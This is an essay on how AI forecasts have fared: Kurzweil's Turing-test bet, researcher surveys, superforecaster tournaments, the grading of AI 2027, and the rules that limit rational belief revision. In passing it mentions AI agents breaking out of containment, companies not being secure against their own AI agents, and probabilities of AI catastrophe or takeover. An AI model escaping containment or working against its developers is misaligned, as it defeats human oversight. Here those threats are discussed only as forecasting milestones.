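| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although some are very small. People who worked on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose it as a career. The table can't show which group was more accurate, because that depends on when AI arrives.

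Armstrong and Sotala also compared all the predictions with the 15 that had already failed. The predicted waits for AI looked much the same in both groups, so they suspected that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. AI Impacts objects that predictions of short waits fail first. Suppose that in 1985 a third of forecasters predicted a wait of ten years, a third twenty and a third fifty, and that forecasters in 2010 divided in the same way. By 2012, only the ten- and twenty-year predictions from 1985 would have failed. The failed predictions would then show much shorter waits than the whole collection, although forecasters' habits hadn't changed. A match between the two groups is therefore not a sign that habits stayed the same.

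AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries from a collection of AI predictions, which left 65. It found that people writing before and after 2000 predicted similar waits for AI to arrive. Since AI had changed a good deal, this is some evidence, though not conclusive, that forecasters were not responding much to what they saw.

The collection is a poor basis for the claim that AI predictions always fail. Only 15 of the 95 had failed by 2012, and the median date was 2030, so nobody could yet check most of the predictions. It isn't a fair sample of expert opinion either. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts also estimates that people who volunteer a date in public give one about a decade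 earlier than similar people give in surveys.

### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that forecasters tend to expect AI near the end of their own lives, just early enough to rescue them from death. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law held, it would support the comparison with religious prophecy, because forecasters would be choosing their dates out of a wish to be saved.

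Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates for AI (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. That is not much more than the 17% or so that chance would produce if the gaps were spread evenly over 30 years on either side.

Forecasters' ages provide a better test. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their lives, 70-year-old forecasters would predict a much shorter wait than 30-year-olds. AI Impacts found almost no relation between age and predicted wait. The correlation was −0.017, while a perfect match to this pattern would be close to −1.

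A looser version of the claim, that people predict AI within their lifetimes, is often true but means less. The most popular answer is 20 years, and a 35-year-old who gives it will probably still be alive then. They would give the same answer even if they had no interest in living forever.

### What Kurzweil's two dates mean

Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity will come in about 2045. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges hold typed conversations with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Kurzweil believes that a machine that passes the test has intelligence indistinguishable from a human's.

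The 2045 date comes from a calculation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. He expects $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expects the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing, a billion times as much, so each year's new computers would perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains combined. He doesn't call this the singularity, because he thinks the change would not yet be profound enough. He places the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and a year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

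AI Impacts complains that Kurzweil doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion. On his own assumptions, the choice hardly affects the date. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, and fitting them between 2032 and 2045 means one doubling about every five months. At that speed, lowering the threshold from a billion to a million would bring the date forward by only about four years. The assumed speed matters far more. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubled every year from 2032, it would reach the threshold in about 2062, and if it doubled every two years, in about 2092.

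Software is a bigger gap. Kurzweil agrees that computing power is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the rest to come from reverse-engineering the brain, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about once a year. But understanding doesn't necessarily grow as fast as data, and AI Impacts notes that he never worked out whether the software would be ready in time for the hardware. Today's leading chatbots learned mainly from text written by people and were not copied from brain scans. If one of them passes the test by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but partly wrong about the reason.

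It is also unclear what would count as failure in 2045. Anyone will be able to check whether $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, but people could argue for years about whether Kurzweil's other condition, a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", has been met. For 2029, by contrast, he agreed to detailed rules.

### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the $20,000 stake goes with interest to a charity of the winner's choice. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

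Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. That makes 24 hours of typed conversation in a single trial, and a session has at least three trials. The people try to seem as human as possible, and everyone may lie about their history. The judges then decide who is human and rank the candidates from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

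- At least two of the three judges think it is human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The test is hard, since a chatbot can't get through two hours with a few jokes and changes of subject. Even a computer that the judges couldn't tell from a person would sometimes fail the ranking, because it has to tie with or outrank two of the three real people. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins.

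The rules leave some room for argument because they don't specify how many trials in a session the computer must pass, and a committee has to settle the details. The committee consists of Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they appoint, and a third person whose position is between theirs. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change the general rules if these prove unfair or unworkable, and the committee can do so only if one of them is unavailable. But the two sides have equal weight on the committee, which is much better than letting a forecaster judge his own prediction.

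In 2014 the organisers of a much easier contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil did not claim this as a success for his forecast. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

Kurzweil has been less strict about being late. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he imagines a computer that fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money, but argues that his vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", since his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. A score that rewards closeness would support him, because four years is a small error for a forecast made in 2002. He also made this argument 19 years before the deadline, so he didn't invent it to excuse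 a miss. But he set no limit on how late the computer could be, and he should say whether 2040 would also be essentially correct.

### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Kurzweil has also published hundreds of smaller predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and both he and outsiders have since graded parts of it. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* how two groups of volunteers judged the predictions for 2009, and in 2020 he organised another assessment of those for 2019.

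| Who graded, and for which year | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, 2009 | 86% | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
| Nine volunteers, 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers, 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2019 | About 25% | About 65% |

Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009, of which he called 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Armstrong split the same material into 172 statements for nine volunteers to grade. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list, grading each one on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" as the middle point.

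Kurzweil gave himself a score 44 percentage points higher than the nine volunteers gave him. Only 8 of those points came from predictions he labeled "essentially correct", which he expected to come true within a couple of years. Without that label, he would still have given himself 78%. The volunteers were not especially strict about dates either, because Armstrong told them to accept anything that had come true by 2011.

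Most of the gap seems to come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He later marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with many pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and he reached nearly that number partly by counting several processors in one device. His readings are possible, but few people in 1999 would have taken a phone in a pocket for a computer embedded in clothing.

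The volunteers may have scored too harshly. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that some didn't know how far certain technologies had spread, and that any vague prediction will look worse to a stranger than to its author. The score also depends on how the predictions are divided. Kurzweil predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for predicting that local roads wouldn't change.

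No percentage is a natural pass mark, because a forecaster could score 90% by predicting only obvious things. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were quite specific, so getting 42% right ten years ahead is respectable. Armstrong considers him an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

The results for 2019 were worse, and about half of the grades were an outright "false". All 34 volunteers rejected the same five of the 105 statements, including predictions that telephone calls would routinely have three-dimensional images and that people could feel a fully convincing virtual world. They gave their best marks to the predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major political issue despite strong encryption.

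Readers of these results wondered whether Kurzweil was just early. If everything comes ten years late, his predictions for 2029 should come true in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thought, they should come true in 2059, because he made them in 1999. But his errors varied by field. One commenter noticed that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software, with speech recognition and machine translation reaching the level he described only shortly before 2020. His Turing test prediction is about software, so his misses on virtual reality may be weak evidence about it.

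### Two dates that have hardly moved

Kurzweil changed his forecast once. In 1990 he expected computers to pass the Turing test around 2020, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, but by the time of the bet in 2002 he had settled on 2029. In 2005 he gave 2045 as the date for the singularity, and he repeated both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

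Keeping the same date takes some courage, because a forecaster who moves it every year may never face a clear miss. Kurzweil has kept his, so everyone knows when to check it. He also committed to it long in advance. With 95 timelines spread over a century, one will probably be right by luck, and picking out that forecaster afterwards would mean little. Kapor picked out Kurzweil in 2002 by betting against him, so a machine passing the Turing test by 2029 would be real evidence in Kurzweil's favour.

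Kurzweil's decision to keep the same date is harder to defend. The years without a machine passing the Turing test should have pushed his median later, though only slightly if he had thought an early pass very unlikely. Suppose that in 2005 his median was the end of 2029 and he gave only a 10% chance of a pass before the end of 2026. If his forecast followed a bell curve, removing that 10% would move the median by three or four months. But the same curve would have put just a 10% chance on a pass after 2032, and hardly anyone could justify that much precision about an invention 24 years away.

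Kurzweil's better defence is that he extrapolated a trend and the trend continued. In 2010 he updated his graphs of computing power and found them on course, which was a legitimate reason to keep the date he had read off them. But the graphs covered only hardware. They couldn't show whether faster computers would learn to converse like people, which was what his critics doubted. If his picture of 2019 had come largely true, he would surely have counted it as evidence for 2029, so its failure should have made him somewhat less confident in that date. He could have kept 2029 as the most likely year and given more probability to the 2030s and 2040s, but nobody can tell whether he did, because he publishes a date without a distribution.

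Even so, 2029 looked much more plausible in late 2026 than when Kurzweil chose it. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025 the site showed an 85% chance that Kurzweil would win, based on 525 forecasters. On a related question about a long Turing test with well-informed judges, the median forecast was May 2029, with a range that ran to October 2033. The second forecast is noticeably less favourable to him, so the result may depend heavily on how strict the committee is.

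Kurzweil's date of 2045 used to be among the earliest that a well-known person would defend. Now at least one forecaster at the AI Futures Project expects something more impressive to happen before 2028.

Greater intelligence won't automatically win him the bet, though. The computer has to pass for an ordinary person during hours of questioning, which means making human mistakes and hiding anything it does too fast or too well. Companies generally train their chatbots to admit to being AI, so someone would have to prepare a system specially for the test. The rules schedule a final session in 2029, but a committee member who wants an earlier one has to find the money for it.

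## Scoring recent forecasts against what AI has done

Readers can judge today's AI forecasters before 2029 because many of their predictions about test scores, competition results and company revenues have already come due. For each one, a reader can record whether the forecast was too fast (AI took longer than expected) or too slow (AI got there sooner), by how much, and whether the result fell inside the forecaster's stated range. The direction matters because critics accuse AI forecasters of habitually expecting things too soon. If the critics were right, nearly all the misses would be too fast.

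Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can bias the results. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to score 50% on a test by the end of 2026. If AI passes that score in April, the forecast was too slow, but nobody can call it too fast until the year is over. Anyone who counts the misses in April will therefore find only forecasts that were too slow. The fairest method is to score every question whose deadline has passed, but much of the published scoring doesn't do this.

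### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the first, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By then, six of the median forecasts had clearly proved too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it had not. Their median forecast for the high-school essay was 2023, which was exactly right.

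All six of the slow forecasts had the same median, 2026. They covered tasks as different as transcribing speech in many accents and writing simple Python programs, and AI did each task in 2021 or 2022. The researchers may well have given a round ten years for anything that sounded moderately hard.

Grace put the same questions to 738 researchers in 2022, most of them new to the survey. This time AI reached nine milestones before the median forecast date and none after it. That is partly because Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and every median was 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening by then. If their forecasts were well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early.

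Some of the answers were wrong on the day the researchers gave them. An AI called Pluribus had beaten champion poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 median for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. (Since one program met all five, these are closer to one big surprise than to five separate ones.)

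Alexander suspects that researchers who haven't thought much about a question choose a wait that sounds about right. If "hard but not impossible" always means six years, people will answer 2022 when asked in 2016, and 2028 when asked in 2022. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later, about half the shift expected if the wait had stayed the same. If he is right, some of the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was luck.

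The wording of the question also made a large difference. In 2016 the median forecast was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace asked instead about every *occupation*, the median was 2138. The median for tasks had barely changed by 2022, when it was 2060, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a median of 2047 from 2,778 responses a year later.

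*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field, which would tend to make forecasts too early. But the researchers' forecast for the hardest milestone in mathematics was decades too late.

### A Millennium Prize problem

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. A December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of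 fluids (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges*).

The researchers' forecasts had not been getting more accurate beforehand. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives the corresponding wait from the 2023 survey as 27 years, which points to 2050. A year later, the predicted wait was about 30 years. The difference is small and different people answered, but AI was improving quickly at mathematics, so the predicted wait should have got shorter.

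We can't tell from a median alone how surprised the researchers should have been. If they thought the chance was the same each year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. The same median implies a much lower chance if they thought AI needed decades of preparatory work first.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who writes about AI forecasts, did publish a probability, giving AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He now calls that "woefully off". A forecaster who had said 50% would have scored better on this question, having given the outcome about seven times the probability Todd did. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who did predict it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

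Some forecasts of this event look worse than they were. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) opened in October of that year and had a median of December 2035. For a solution to count, the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Journals can take years over a long proof, so a forecaster who expected the solution in 2030 might reasonably have answered 2033.

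The event also matters because sceptics had named it in advance. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues used to dismiss the idea of AI taking over the world by listing what they would have to see first, including AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving Millennium problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, concludes that "the wild prophecies have come true". He is especially impatient with people who now say that nobody ever doubted AI could do such things, then name some new feat that would change their minds. Critics accuse failed prophets of the same trick. But the sceptics had offered these events as warning signs of dangerous AI, so their arrival doesn't mean that AGI has arrived.

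### Superforecasters and subject experts

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records at predicting world events, usually political ones. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By 2025, it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Those questions had known deadlines and covered several subjects besides AI, so they are better evidence than a list of AI's recent achievements.

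The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved. Three of these results are scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

| What happened | Experts gave it | Superforecasters gave it | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
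| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| AI's score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that is too high, because all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected. Counting them as a single surprise would give about 3 or 4 to 1, and the right figure is somewhere between that and 65 to 1.

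The same people overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times too high. So they did not generally underestimate technology. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

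Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the existing trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical forecaster, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

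In 2025 the institute started LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year at a steady rate, and AI did this within a year of the report. This question is much easier to settle than the one on Metaculus because it counts substantial help, so nobody has to decide how much of the work the AI did alone.

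Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he published a comparison of his and the panel's forecasts with the results so far. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of problems from programming contests.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
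| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most of the panel: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | Panel too slow; Todd on track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most of the panel: 4% | 5.7% | Too slow |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
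| Revenue rate of all leading AI companies, end of 2026 | Todd: $225 billion | Not yet known | Possibly too fast |

Todd's FrontierMath forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. He forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and AI had almost reached it more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, AI scored more than twice his forecast a year before the forecast date.

Four of the six questions had deadlines at the end of 2026 but already had a definite or likely answer by October. Counting them before the deadline makes it easier to find forecasts that were too slow than ones that were too fast. The forecasts for the two tests will still be too slow at the deadline, because a record score can't go down. Only Todd's revenue forecast might look better now than it will at the deadline. He thinks it may prove too high, though still within his range.

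Todd gives two reasons for his misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how scores rise. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar amount of progress might take it from 10% to 20%, but he had been expecting about 12%. These are good explanations because they change how he makes forecasts. He says his forecasts have been more accurate since he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

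Forecasters who expected rapid progress sometimes predicted it accurately or overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose respondents mostly expected rapid progress, with half expecting machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, though they expected a score of 88% on a software repair test by the end of 2025 and the best score was 81%. The blogger behind Planned Obsolescence registered predictions in December 2024 that were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. The large underestimates of test scores came mainly from people who had already expected slower progress.

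In a podcast, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used this disagreement in *How well can large language models predict the future?* to introduce an update of ForecastBench, a test that compares AI models with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, so Cowen was right, at least on that test.

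### The grading of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*'s authors are among the people critics compare to failed prophets. They filled the scenario with figures partly so that people could check them later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the figures for 2025.

Each prediction gets a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means the world is moving at the scenario's speed, and 0.5 means half that speed. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion that June, after about two months. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, after about six months, so its multiplier is about a third on a simple comparison of times.

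Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories such as computing power and revenue, scored each category and averaged the scores, which gave about 65%. They judged most of the predictions without numbers, such as impressive but unreliable AI agents, to be on schedule.

*AI 2027*'s worst miss on a coding test was on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how well AI fixes real software faults. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The scenario's revenue forecasts were too low. OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and the gap later grew much wider. Todd notes that the scenario gave the leading company $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion.

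In August 2026 the authors graded the scenario again and put the pace at 70% to 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists public salience, meaning how much AI is on people's minds, as their biggest error. They had expected it to rise in a particular survey, which showed no increase. Another miss was the prediction that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give priority to acquiring computing power. The authors think they would probably have heard if that had happened. They also doubt that the leading American companies are as secure as the scenario predicted, because the companies are not yet secure against their own AI agents. The scenario put China six months behind, which was close to one estimate of four months.

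### Whether the grade depends on the graders

The authors graded their own forecasts and had to make several choices in doing so. Kurzweil gave his own predictions marks twice as high as volunteers did, so it is worth checking how the authors' grades change under other choices.

The result depends most on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so a plain average would largely measure how fast companies acquired chips. They averaged by category to avoid this, which made the scenario look worse. The table shows when the scenario's 2027 events would happen at each pace, counting from its publication date and assuming the pace stays constant.

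| Way of averaging (February 2026) | Pace | AI automates coding | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Categories, lowest result | 58% | Spring 2028 | Early 2030 |
| Authors' headline figure | 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Mean of the 15 predictions | 75% | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| Median of the 15 predictions | 84% | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The choice of average changes the forecast date for superintelligence by about a year and a half. The authors expected later dates than those in their 65% row because they thought growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers would slow.

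Another choice is which curve to use when scoring the forecast for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, because the group's 2025 graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on the published curve, but 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model that was supposed to have produced it. Someone testing the model should use 104%, but a reader judging what the group told the public should use 66%, because nobody could have known about the other curve from the graph.

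The low score for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, is also debatable. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the 17% score came mostly from lowering their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. When they wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. The AI Futures Project later decided that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally believed it was at the start of the year. Uplift therefore did grow in 2025, but from a lower starting point. The authors still counted this against themselves, which seems right, since they had misjudged uplift both when they wrote and for the end of the year.

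The August regrading is harder to defend. It dropped some old predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, among them the SWE-bench prediction that had missed. It also left out the Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data and split the uplift estimate into public and internal versions. There may be good reasons to stop tracking a test whose date has passed, but the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% now reflects both faster progress and a different list of questions, and a reader can't tell how much comes from each. Publishing an updated score for the February list alongside the new one would have solved this.

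The authors also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public salience, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier. They may be right. It would be reasonable to change the measure for future predictions, but the old prediction should stay in the record as a miss. To their credit, they still called it their biggest error.

Other people's checks don't suggest that the authors were especially lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from autumn 2025, judged progress to be only about one month behind the scenario. A pace of 65% over the ten months to February would put it three or four months behind. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* was less favourable and pointed to the weak results on coding tests. A co-author of the scenario replied there that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, but admitted he had never said so. He also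 accepted that the results should push expected dates slightly later.

Every way of averaging puts actual progress at between 58% and 90% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so the scenario was too fast overall, but by less than a factor of two. The figure could be 65% or 84% depending on the grader's choices, and I wouldn't rely on it to date anything to within a year. Simon and Newell expected a computer chess champion in ten years and it took 40, a pace of 25%. *AI 2027* has done much better so far, although over less than two years.

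This grade also has different implications for each author's own forecast. If progress continues at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the superintelligence it describes would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, so he should have expected roughly this pace. Lifland's was 2031, so if the pace holds, progress will have been slower than the scenario but faster than he forecast.

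### How much the direction of the errors proves

Todd judges that, overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who forecasts AI expects too much too soon. Someone who had applied that idea in 2022 or 2024 by moving every forecast later would have made most of them less accurate.

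The forecasts that proved too slow are weaker evidence in defense of the people critics have in mind, because most came from other people. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal never predicted imminent AGI, and most LEAP forecasts were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies were predicting. A critic can accept that these cautious forecasts were too slow and still say that the bold ones are too fast. The evidence on the bold forecasts is mixed, since *AI 2027* was moderately too fast on most measures and too slow on revenue. Its errors are much smaller than the critics' comparison with Miller suggests, but its record is not a run of successes.

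Scoring well on tests also falls far short of AGI. Companies can train AI to do well on problems whose answers a computer can check, but such problems are rarer in ordinary jobs. Todd had made a version of this argument. In mathematics, though, the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas turned out to be small, and he had expected a larger one.

Sceptics have a better case on the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. AI companies' revenue grew faster than people predicted, but at $100 billion a year it is only about a third of one percent of American GDP. Anyone who had inferred from the test scores that AI would have transformed the economy by now would have been badly wrong. But this is weak evidence for the sceptics over forecasters like Todd, because he thought there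 was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and also wrote that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

Readers also can't settle the long-term questions by trusting whoever did best on the short-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy so far and their views on the chance of a catastrophe by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently hold any one view.

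The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

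## Testing whether a series of revisions is rational

The scores on tests and revenues can't show who is right about AGI itself, so critics often look at how AGI forecasts have changed. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020, 2027 by the end of 2022 and late 2030 in January 2026. Probability theory limits how a rational person's forecasts can change, and outsiders can check some of these limits without knowing what evidence the person saw. But the limits apply to probabilities, so a list of years like Kokotajlo's is almost impossible to fault, even though a reader might conclude from it that he is making it up as he goes along.

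### What the martingale property forbids

The martingale property is the rule that a rational person's expected future probability equals their present one. Suppose someone says 40% today. They can work out what probability they would hold after each possible piece of news next month, then average these, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. If the average is 60%, they already have a reason to say 60%.

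A rational person can sometimes predict the direction of their next change of mind, although people often think this breaks the rule that expected changes must average zero. Joe Carlsmith, who was working on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, explained why it doesn't in a May 2023 essay, using the example of someone about to open the newspaper who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election. There is a 99% chance that their confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero even though they can be almost certain of the direction.

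The rule also limits large changes. If a probability has a chance c of growing to x times its present value, that possibility alone contributes c × x times the present value to the average, so c can't exceed 1/x. A rational person therefore never gives more than a 50% chance that a probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Suppose a sceptic in 2024 gave AGI a 5% chance by 2030, but would have gone to 50% on seeing AI solve a Millennium Prize problem. That sceptic had to think such a solution at most 10% likely, because a higher chance would have required an AGI forecast above 5% already.

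The limit applies to believers too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of their confidence ever dropping to 99%. Someone who is 100% sure, as Miller said he was, should expect never to change their mind.

Carlsmith thinks people break the rule because powerful AI doesn't feel real to them until they see it. He broke it himself in a report on AI risk, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These estimates implied that he would think catastrophe only about 8% likely once such AI existed. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than that, so his 5% was too low. Forecasters can run the same check on arrival dates by asking what they would predict if the next few years went as they expect.

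### Why the median can keep receding

A forecaster whose median moves later every year isn't necessarily breaking the rule, even if anyone could have foreseen the direction, because the average has to include the possibility that AGI arrives.

The invented forecast with a median at the end of 2031 gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it doesn't arrive by then, the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 falls from 50% to 37.5%, only because time has passed. The forecaster can see in advance that this fall has an 80% chance of happening. In the other 20% of cases, AGI has arrived and the probability is 100%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 37.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 50%, the same as the original forecast.

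Average dates balance in the same way. Suppose AGI is certain to arrive within 20 years and every date is equally likely, so the average date is ten years away. The next year has a 95% chance of passing without AGI, which would move the average date half a year later. It has a 5% chance of including AGI's arrival, on average halfway through the year, which is nine and a half years earlier than expected. Each shift multiplied by its probability is 0.475 years, so the two cancel out.

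A rational forecaster's revisions to a median date don't have to average out to zero. Take the forecaster who gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving every year. Each year that AGI doesn't arrive, the median moves a full year later. Averaging in the chance that AGI arrives next year still gives a date three or four months later than today's median, so this forecaster should expect the median to move later.

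Because AGI hasn't arrived, at least by the forecasters' definitions, critics' lists of revisions can't include the sudden arrival that would have balanced the delays. Even if all forecasters were rational, the dates in these lists would tend to move later unless news about AI pushed them earlier.

### Movement and uncertainty

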